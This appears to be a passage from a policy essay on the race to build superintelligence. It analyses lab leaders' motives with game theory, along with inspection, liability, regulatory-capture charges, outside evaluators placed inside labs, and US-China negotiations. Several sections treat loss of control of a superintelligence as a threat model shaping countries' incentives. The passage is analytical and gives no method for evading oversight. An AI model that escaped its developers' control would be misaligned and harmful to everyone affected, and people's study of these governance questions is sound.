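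Rotblat's biographer, Brown (2025), writes in *The physicist who fought war and cancer* that the circumstances of his departure were "far more complicated than the moralistic account" he published 40 years later, though "no less noble". His wife was missing in Poland, and James Chadwick, who led the British scientists, saw advantages in having him back in Liverpool. Rotblat himself wrote that he couldn't guarantee he would behave differently if a similar situation arose.

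The comparison with AI is imperfect, because the Manhattan Project's staff worked in secret for a government at war, and Japan was still fighting. AI researchers can resign in public, and several have. But the labs already give reasons for building superintelligence that would still apply if they had no rivals, including curing disease and universal prosperity. If Chinese labs gave up, American labs could carry on for those reasons, just as the bomb's builders carried on to end the war.

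### Who set the rules?

People created each part of the structure that drives the race. OpenAI's founders decided to add a competitor. Officials who talk of global dominance give their rivals more reason for hostility. Lawmakers decide whether a company may gain an advantage by skipping safety tests. Rendall and colleagues urge the United States to avoid provoking China into a race and to work on safety both alone and with others. Despite the pessimistic results of their games, Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that AI has no predetermined path. They came to believe that information and lobbying aren't enough and that somebody has to change the incentives.

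Adding a regulator to the model suggests that a minimum safety level could greatly reduce the risk. In the worst case in the first table, with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader could not raise its safety level above 0.2 without losing. If neither team were allowed to go below 0.6, the leader could raise its safety to 0.8 and still win. The chance of disaster would fall from 80% to 20%, with no change in enmity. But the rule has to bind both teams, and someone has to be able to measure safety well enough to enforce it.

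Labs could also start without a regulator. One expert in the Delphi study thought the industry could do "very easy things" to cool the race with only a little coordination. Developers could set up a jointly owned insurance company, use it to police one another, and agree on minimum standards. Each would then lose money if another caused an accident. The expert was less sure what would work between countries. An insurer could also hardly cover a catastrophe that bankrupted its owners.

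Armstrong and colleagues propose other remedies, including sharing discoveries and merging rival teams. A merger reduces enmity and the number of competitors, but it leaves fewer people in control of the technology. For that reason, a merger might be welcome to someone worried mainly about accidents but not to someone worried mainly about power.

Competition is a weaker excuse for racing if the rules can change. A lab head who races only because rivals would otherwise win should want a rule that slows everyone down, and should be willing to give up some advantage to get it. Altman once proposed to the Senate a licensing agency that might have imposed such a rule. He later asked for lighter regulation, and he may have had good reasons, since an American licence wouldn't bind Chinese labs and the agency might have worked badly. But he can't say that competition left him no alternative to racing,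 because he had proposed one himself.

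## What do the motives imply for agreements on safety?

A lab head who says he would slow down if everyone else did may well be telling the truth. Whether he would keep an agreement to slow down depends on how he ranks four outcomes: both sides hold back, both race, only his side races, or only the other side races. Game theorists have names for the three rankings that matter most here. In this table, 4 is a side's best outcome and 1 is its worst.

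| Outcome for one side | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| It races alone | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| It holds back alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In an assurance game, each side likes mutual restraint best and races only if it expects the other to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back than if both raced. In deadlock, a side prefers the race even to mutual restraint, so it has no reason to negotiate restraint.

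Someone who races purely out of fear is in an assurance game, because he has no reason to go on once his rival stops. A profit-seeker is more often in a prisoner's dilemma. He would welcome a slowdown that saved every company money, but would prefer one that bound only his competitors. A power-seeker may also be in a prisoner's dilemma, or in deadlock if he expects to win. Someone who believes in a mission can be in any of these three games. An idealist who mainly fears an accident wants everyone to slow down, while one who thinks millions of people will die for each year of delay may prefer the race for humanitarian reasons. So a negotiator can't tell from the sincerity of a lab's leader whether he wants a deal.

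The two sides may also rank the outcomes differently. If one side prefers a race to mutual restraint (a preference known as deadlock), it will race whatever the other does. The other may prefer mutual restraint, but it can then only race or hold back alone, so it races too.

### How much trust is enough?

Here is the assurance game with both sides' scores, A's first:

| | B holds back | B races |
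|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Let p be the probability, in A's eyes, that B will hold back. Restraint is at least as good for A as racing when

4p + 1(1 − p) ≥ 3p + 2(1 − p)

which simplifies to p ≥ 1/2. So A should race only if it thinks that B probably will.

Inspection can change this without changing what anyone wants. Suppose inspectors would discover a secret project early enough for A to catch up, which makes holding back alone worth 1.8 instead of 1. The threshold then falls to 1/6. In general,

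trust needed = L ÷ (L + G)

where L is what a side loses by holding back alone instead of joining the race, and G is what it gains from mutual restraint compared with racing alone.

Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence presents this kind of game, which they call a trust dilemma, rather than a prisoner's dilemma. A race could lead to war, loss of control or tyranny at home, so neither country should want to race if it believes the other won't. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a side that races alone gets 2 and one that holds back alone gets 0. (Their printed table seems to swap the last two, but the text makes the meaning clear.) By the formula above, each side does better to hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. They conclude that verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

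That conclusion depends heavily on the numbers. If superintelligence gives its owner a decisive advantage, a country that holds back alone will be at the winner's mercy. Suppose that outcome is worth −10 in the first example instead of 1. L is then 12 and G is still 1, so each side has to be 92% sure that the other will hold back before doing so itself. Katzke and Futerman avoid this result because their figures make a mutual race almost as bad as losing one. Those figures are reasonable only if the race is likely to end in war or loss of control, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is.

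A rational government could race to build superintelligence even if it knew that doing so might kill everyone. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence they build. If they hold back, they see a 20% chance that China will build one, which they consider just as bad as losing control of their own. They will choose to build. But an agreement that cut the chance of China building one to 5% would reverse their choice, even though China might still cheat.

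### When the prize outweighs the danger

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, don't assume which game the two countries are in. In their model, each chooses a normal or an accelerated pace. The country that reaches AGI first gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost, c, for the greater risk of catastrophe. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates still has some chance, x, of finishing first, but it is less than half. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma whenever

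(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

A country can expect to gain x(A − B) by speeding up. If c is larger than this gain, the countries are in an assurance game. For example, if A is 100, B is 20 and x is one-quarter, the expected gain is 20.

| Outcome for one country | If c is 10 | If c is 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the normal pace | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 70 | 50 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |
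| It keeps the normal pace alone | 30 | 10 |

When c is 10, each country accelerates whatever the other does, and both end up with 50 instead of 60. When c is 30, each will keep to the normal pace if it is at least two-thirds sure that the other will. In this model, the level of trust needed is the expected gain divided by c, here 20 ÷ 30. Greater danger therefore makes agreement easier, as long as both governments recognise the danger.

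Motives affect the gap between A and B. Someone who wants the cures and doesn't mind who finds them might put B at 80, and would then need to be only about 17% sure of the other side. A would-be ruler, or an idealist who dreads the rival's victory, might put B at 0 and need to be 83% sure. The gap plays much the same role as enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same dangers, but acknowledge that real governments may not. If Washington puts c at 10 and Beijing puts it at 30, Washington will accelerate whatever Beijing does, and Beijing will follow. Specialists also disagree about the dangers. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could make the world more stable, while Miles Brundage warns that unbridled competition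 invites disaster. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding cumulative risks to the model could create conditions for cooperation.

The prisoner's dilemma is also the usual excuse for racing. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, paraphrases it as "We'd like to stop, you see, but we can't." People who say this are often describing an assurance game, because they claim they would stop if the others did, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma they would keep going even then.

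Even in a prisoner's dilemma, countries that choose repeatedly can sustain restraint by threatening to race forever if the other side cheats. Abraham and colleagues point out that AGI would end the game, after which cheating could no longer be punished. In their model, the threat works best while AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and careful progress brings more benefit than haste in the meantime. Neither condition looks secure for the labs in 2026. Their employees say the companies may be close to automating AI research, and customers tend to reward whoever releases the best model first.

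### Can anyone check?

Arms control is rare even though arms races are expensive. Katzke and Futerman cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who attribute this to the difficulty of inspection. Inspectors must see enough to catch cheating, but a country that shows them that much may reveal secrets an enemy could use. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that inspection works best when the military version of a technology looks different from the civilian one and isn't integrated into the rest of the economy.

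AI in general fails both tests. A model that writes software for a bank can also write it for an army. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would pass both for now, because it would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see. A government could protect its secrets by keeping the computers that train such systems apart from those that run its military AI. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into the chips could provide further checks.

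Rendall and colleagues are less hopeful. They doubt that states would accept enough monitoring, and they expect better algorithms eventually to make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware. For example, if a project needs 100,000 chips today and the requirement halves every year, it will need only about 100 in ten years, too few for satellites to detect. Katzke and Futerman concede in a footnote that such progress would make control harder. A treaty based on counting data centres might therefore delay superintelligence by years, but probably not by decades.

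They also think an agreement might need little enforcement, since the prospect of war would deter cheating once leaders understood the danger. That prospect could be enough to deter frightened governments, but a leader who thinks he can win in secret before anyone reacts would need a stronger deterrent.

Rendall and colleagues put more faith in safety research. No country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share methods for controlling AI. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues also want governments to bring Chinese experts into international forums on AI safety, and think joint research might succeed where a moratorium or an international agency would fail. But research alone wouldn't slow anyone down, and methods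 that make AI easier to control can also make it more useful to a country that is racing.

### Gestures that reveal motives

The political scientist Andrew Kydd argues that when two states distrust each other, one can reassure the other with a gesture that would be too damaging to make if it were planning to take advantage. The gesture should also be small enough for the state to survive if its rival exploits it. One of Kydd's main cases is the end of the Cold War. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe without waiting for the West to do the same. A government that still hoped to invade Western Europe would have wanted to keep those tanks.

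A country could make a comparable gesture in AI by putting some of its best chips under foreign seal. A government that meant to hold back would lose little, while one that meant to race would lose much of what it needed. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 30% chance that Beijing wants mutual restraint. If a government that wanted restraint would make this gesture 80% of the time, and one that meant to race only 20% of the time, the gesture should raise Washington's estimate to 63%, which would be enough to change its decision in the first assurance game.

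Rendall and colleagues say that sharing safety research would also signal cooperative intentions. By Kydd's standard the signal is weak, because a country that wanted to dominate the world would also prefer that its rival not lose control of an AI. Sharing the research is still sensible, since it helps no matter what the other side wants.

The same test applies to companies. Suppose a sincere lab would adopt Anthropic's 14-day wait 80% of the time, and a power-seeking lab would adopt it 60% of the time for the publicity. An observer who thought there was a 30% chance that a lab was sincere should raise that to 36% after seeing it adopt the wait.

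### Matching the remedy to the motive

| Driver | What might hold the actor to an agreement | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | Binding rules, fines and liability for harm | The harm is more than the company could ever pay for |
| Fear | Inspection that shows what rivals are doing | The rival really is cheating |
| Power | Control spread among several bodies, with penalties the actor can't veto | The enforcers want power too |
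| Belief in a mission | A binding outside judgement on whether a system is safe | The believer is certain that the judges are wrong |

Liability works well on companies that seek profit, because it makes them pay for the damage their products do. But it works poorly against the largest dangers, because a company can't lose more than it is worth, and nobody could sue after a disaster that killed everyone. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion releases a model with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company expects to lose at most $10 billion.

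Inspection reassures a rival who is racing out of fear, but if a developer is seeking power, it only lets the public see what he is doing. To stop him, someone he cannot dismiss should have the authority to shut down his computers. A body with that authority would itself be worth capturing for anyone who seeks power. Dividing its powers would reduce this risk, for example by having inspectors report to a court as well as to a minister.

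A few remedies work even if no one knows what motivates each actor. A minimum safety standard with outside inspection and real penalties would bind the greedy and the ambitious, assure the fearful that their rivals were bound too, and restrain idealists who underestimated the danger. Sharing safety methods also helps whatever the motive, but promises and joint declarations are useful mainly among actors who already prefer restraint.

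### The calls for a slowdown

*Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 statement by employees of frontier labs, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. This remedy suits a race driven by fear. The signers evidently thought that restraint was possible if companies and countries could check on one another.

When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, he warned that commercial incentives could spur a "race to the bottom". Altman, Musk and Hassabis all agreed within hours, according to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026). Altman replied that OpenAI had been discussing the same subject for weeks and would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access" (quoted in Manton Reece's blog post *Pacing the frontier*).

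The speed of their agreement is weak evidence of their motives. People in an assurance game would welcome the proposal, but so would people in a prisoner's dilemma, who also prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race and might hope to cheat later. Even people in deadlock could praise it, because praise doesn't commit them to anything. Their response to a binding rule would be better evidence.

On 30 November, Amodei proposed five principles for safety legislation in his second essay. Frontier labs would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators to their offices. They would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and the government could block training that it judged too risky. Amodei still opposes a general pause. As Parekh notes, Anthropic's voluntary wait is much shorter than the one it wants the law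 to impose. The shorter wait is consistent with fear of falling behind, but a company that wanted credit without giving up much would also choose one.

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that the proposals met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. But Mowshowitz goes through the principles one by one and finds that OpenAI also wants to pace development. Politics may be a bigger obstacle than the other labs. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, says that members want stricter AI rules but that any bill must survive a veto by a president who prefers light regulation.

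David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported, meaning that an industry bends regulation to its own benefit, often to keep out competitors. Sacks had already said in September that the companies should make their own technology safe, and told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". He thinks product liability, rather than a system of approvals, should discipline the labs, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Strict European liability rules take effect on 9 December 2026 and will soon provide some evidence of how well that approach works.

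Chatbot subscribers raised another objection on 18 September, when they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company. They alleged that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors, the Associated Press reported. A slowdown resembles a cartel because companies that agree to release fewer or weaker products can spend less and charge more, whether or not the agreement makes anyone safer.

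### Who would gain?

One way to test the charge of capture is to ask who would gain from each proposal, including the one Sacks prefers.

| Proposal | Who would probably gain | Who would probably lose |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments and outside tests | Large labs that already do them, and the testers | Companies just entering the frontier |
| Evaluators inside labs | The public, and labs that already have them | Labs with problems to hide |
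| A 60-to-90-day wait | The leader or its pursuers, depending on the wording | The other group |
| Government power to block training | Labs behind the leader, and officials | The leader |
| An exemption from competition law | The labs that take part in the talks | Their customers, if the talks go beyond safety |
| Liability instead of approvals | Labs that want to release models quickly | Victims of harms too big to compensate |

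The argument that safety rules serve regulatory capture is strongest for testing. If testing costs $20 million a year, it would take less than 0.04% of Anthropic's revenue, which is running at more than $60 billion, but 4% of the revenue of a company with $500 million in sales. Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly said that rules should exempt smaller companies that aren't at the frontier. Such an exemption would protect most startups, but not a company trying to become Anthropic's next serious rival.

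Whether the waiting period preserves a leading lab's advantage depends on which models it covers. Suppose Anthropic finishes a record-breaking model in January and a competitor matches it in April. If every lab must wait 90 days after beating its own previous best, Anthropic can use its model for research from April and the competitor from July, so Anthropic keeps its three-month lead. If the rule covers only models better than anyone else's, both can start in April and Anthropic loses its lead. Anthropic's voluntary wait applies to each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", which could mean either. The definition Anthropic supports when Congress drafts a bill would be evidence of whether the company is trying to protect its lead.

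The government's power to block training is the hardest proposal to explain as regulatory capture, because a leading lab would usually be the first to reach a dangerous capability and so the first to be stopped. Amodei is also offering this power to a government that has labelled his company a supply-chain risk. He may expect a friendlier administration or a sympathetic agency by the time the power matters, but he can't be sure of either.

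The request for an exemption from competition law deserves more suspicion. Amodei asked for a narrow exemption to cover talks about safety. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request "a ruse" and proposes its own structure for safety talks. Altman weakened the case for an exemption by saying that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could let labs discuss dangerous capabilities while forbidding them to discuss prices or release dates. A lab that only wanted safety would lose little by accepting those limits.

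Parts of Amodei's plan would help Anthropic and other parts would probably hurt it. Even a self-serving proposal can be good policy. Fire inspections, for example, are useful even if the owner of the safest hotel in town lobbied for them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, agrees with Amodei about commercial incentives but points out that Amodei's company is winning the race and was preparing to sell shares. Karpf wants someone other than the industry to set the limits, which would be right whether or not Amodei is sincere.

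### Inspectors inside the labs

The labs have already begun to carry out the part of the plan that involves evaluators. In October Anthropic let in six people from METR, whom it compared to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can demand narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations may publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

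Karpf (2026) objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank examiners matter because the government can punish a bank, but METR can't punish anyone. METR also depends on the labs for access, which might make it reluctant to offend them. It hasn't seemed reluctant so far: in November it said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

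However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. Anthropic faces the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe for countries, because the facts that would prove whether it is accelerating would also show its competitors how to accelerate. An inspector could avoid this problem by reporting confidentially to a regulator, which could act on the evidence without publishing it.

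If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to slow down, each would want to know whether the other was complying. METR has a presence in both companies, so it would also be well placed to confirm that they were keeping to a limit, without passing on technical secrets. The two companies would have to permit this, and doing so would be a fairly easy way to show that they wanted the agreement to last.

### Washington and Beijing

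American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but announced no agreement. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Such a pledge is almost impossible to verify, but there is little need to, because neither country would normally want a machine to start a nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues warn that a weaker state that was losing ground might feel differently. They recall that the Soviet Union built a system known as the "dead hand" to help it retaliate if its leaders were dead.

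An agreement on superintelligence would be much harder. Each government would have to think the danger serious enough to justify giving up something it might want. Chinese leaders don't seem to be racing to superintelligence, and have begun to allow official discussion of its risks. Trump has called the risk of extinction a hoax and said that guardrails mustn't leave America far behind. If he means both, he sees little danger in a race and great value in winning it, a combination that makes the race a prisoner's dilemma in Abraham and colleagues' model. Better inspection wouldn't solve that, because he would want to race even if he were certain that China was holding back. An accident or evidence about the danger might change his mind.

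Washington could still require a wait between generations of models without Beijing's agreement. Gould and Bostock estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days. If China's best models are about six months behind, American labs could accept that rule and keep roughly two months of their lead. The estimate comes from a single model of AI progress, and the margin would disappear if Chinese spies stole an American model during the wait. Fear of China is a reason to guard the models closely and limit the wait, but on these figures it doesn't justify rejecting a wait altogether.
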